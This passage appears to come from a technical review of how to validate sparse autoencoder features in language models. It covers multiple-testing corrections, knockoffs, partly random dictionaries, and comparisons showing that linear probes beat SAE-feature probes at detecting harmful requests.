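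Using more prompts also helps. With 200 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the largest estimate among the 2,000 ineffective features falls to about 0.34, so the feature with an effect of 0.5 would usually rank above them all.

The second set must not be used to make any earlier choice, including the steering strength and the feature's name. It should also include different kinds of prompt. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an SAE trained on text in which profession and gender are strongly correlated. Interventions on one of its features might fail on text without that correlation, because the feature may have a different function there.

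An investigator who wants a list of real effects also has to decide how many false positives to accept. At the usual 5% significance level, about 100 of the 2,000 ineffective features would pass. Dividing the 5% by 2,000 makes even one false positive unlikely, but then a measured effect must be about 4.1 standard errors above zero to pass. With 50 prompts that threshold is 0.81, so the feature with a real effect of 0.5 would usually fail.

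A less strict approach is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected features. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but has no additional link to the outcome. A classifier is trained to predict whether a film review is positive from the features and their knockoffs together, and each feature gets the score

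W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

If a feature has no association with the outcome, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores below −t therefore estimates the number of false positives above t. For a target rate q, the method uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features at one layer of Pythia-70M and selected 129 with q = 0.1, so at most 11 features had scores at or below −t.

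The 10% limit is an average over repeated experiments, so more than 10% of these particular 129 features could be false. It also relies on a normal approximation to activations that are often zero. Enkhbayar describes the unselected 75% as noise or spurious correlation, but a feature can also miss the threshold because the data are too weak. The method tests whether activations predict a review's sentiment, not whether the features affect the model's output, so it would work as a filter before ablation but not as a replacement for it.

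### Random features and random dictionaries

If removing any frequently active feature damages the model's answers, a drop in accuracy isn't specific to the feature removed and is weak evidence for its name. Hoang and colleagues' experiment addresses this problem with matched controls, because almost any feature would seem to have a large effect when compared with a control that rarely fired.

Random features are also useful as controls when testing names. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same kind of output test as Gur-Arieh and colleagues, with two random features for comparison. Both papers adjust the steering strength so that steering changes the model's predictions by a similar amount for each feature. Otherwise, a judge might recognise the named feature just because its text is the most distorted.

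In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trained dictionary was necessary by training SAEs that kept some of their weights random or close to random. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. The language model itself was fully trained, unlike the random networks that Heap and colleagues used to test label scores.

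These partly random SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to the model's answers.

The directions weren't entirely random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training, and the encoder could learn freely. Purely random directions might therefore not work as well, but the results do show that a good label and a successful edit are only weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units.

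An experiment with artificial data supports this. Korznikov and colleagues generated states from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

An investigator could run the same ranking on a partly random dictionary and compare the two dictionaries' largest effects on new prompts. If the partly random dictionary's effects are just as large, the original effects are real but don't show that the trained SAE found something special. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card, so this check is feasible for a small model.

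### Simple alternatives to an SAE

The named features may also be less useful than a method that doesn't use an SAE. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their test included new jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and harmless prompts that looked harmful.

A linear probe on the model's full state was nearly perfect, even on these new kinds of prompt. The best single SAE feature was much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples well. A probe on about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on the new ones, although the researchers had expected a small set of features to generalise better. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction were also worse than probes on the full state, so some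 of the relevant information was in the error term.

The SAE did help find a mistake in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before comparing the probes, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too.

But the SAE may not have been necessary for this either. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could identify such accidental patterns about as well, such as reading the texts that an ordinary linear probe scored highest. They add in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that probes on SAE features did not consistently beat other methods in difficult conditions, where they might have been expected to help.

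Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority after these and other negative results, but they still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour. Marks, a co-author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, doubts that the harmful-request test reveals much about SAEs, because even a perfect dictionary might not make a probe that uses a few features generalise better than one that uses the whole state. He thinks SAEs are more promising when an investigator knows about an unwanted cue but has no data that separates it from the intended one.

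Marks gives the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. If every doctor in the data is a man and every nurse is a woman, a linear probe can't learn which part of the model's state represents gender alone. Someone who can recognise gender features by their descriptions can remove them without new labelled data. This requires accurate descriptions, which the harmful-request probes didn't use. But he acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words from the text also did well on this task.
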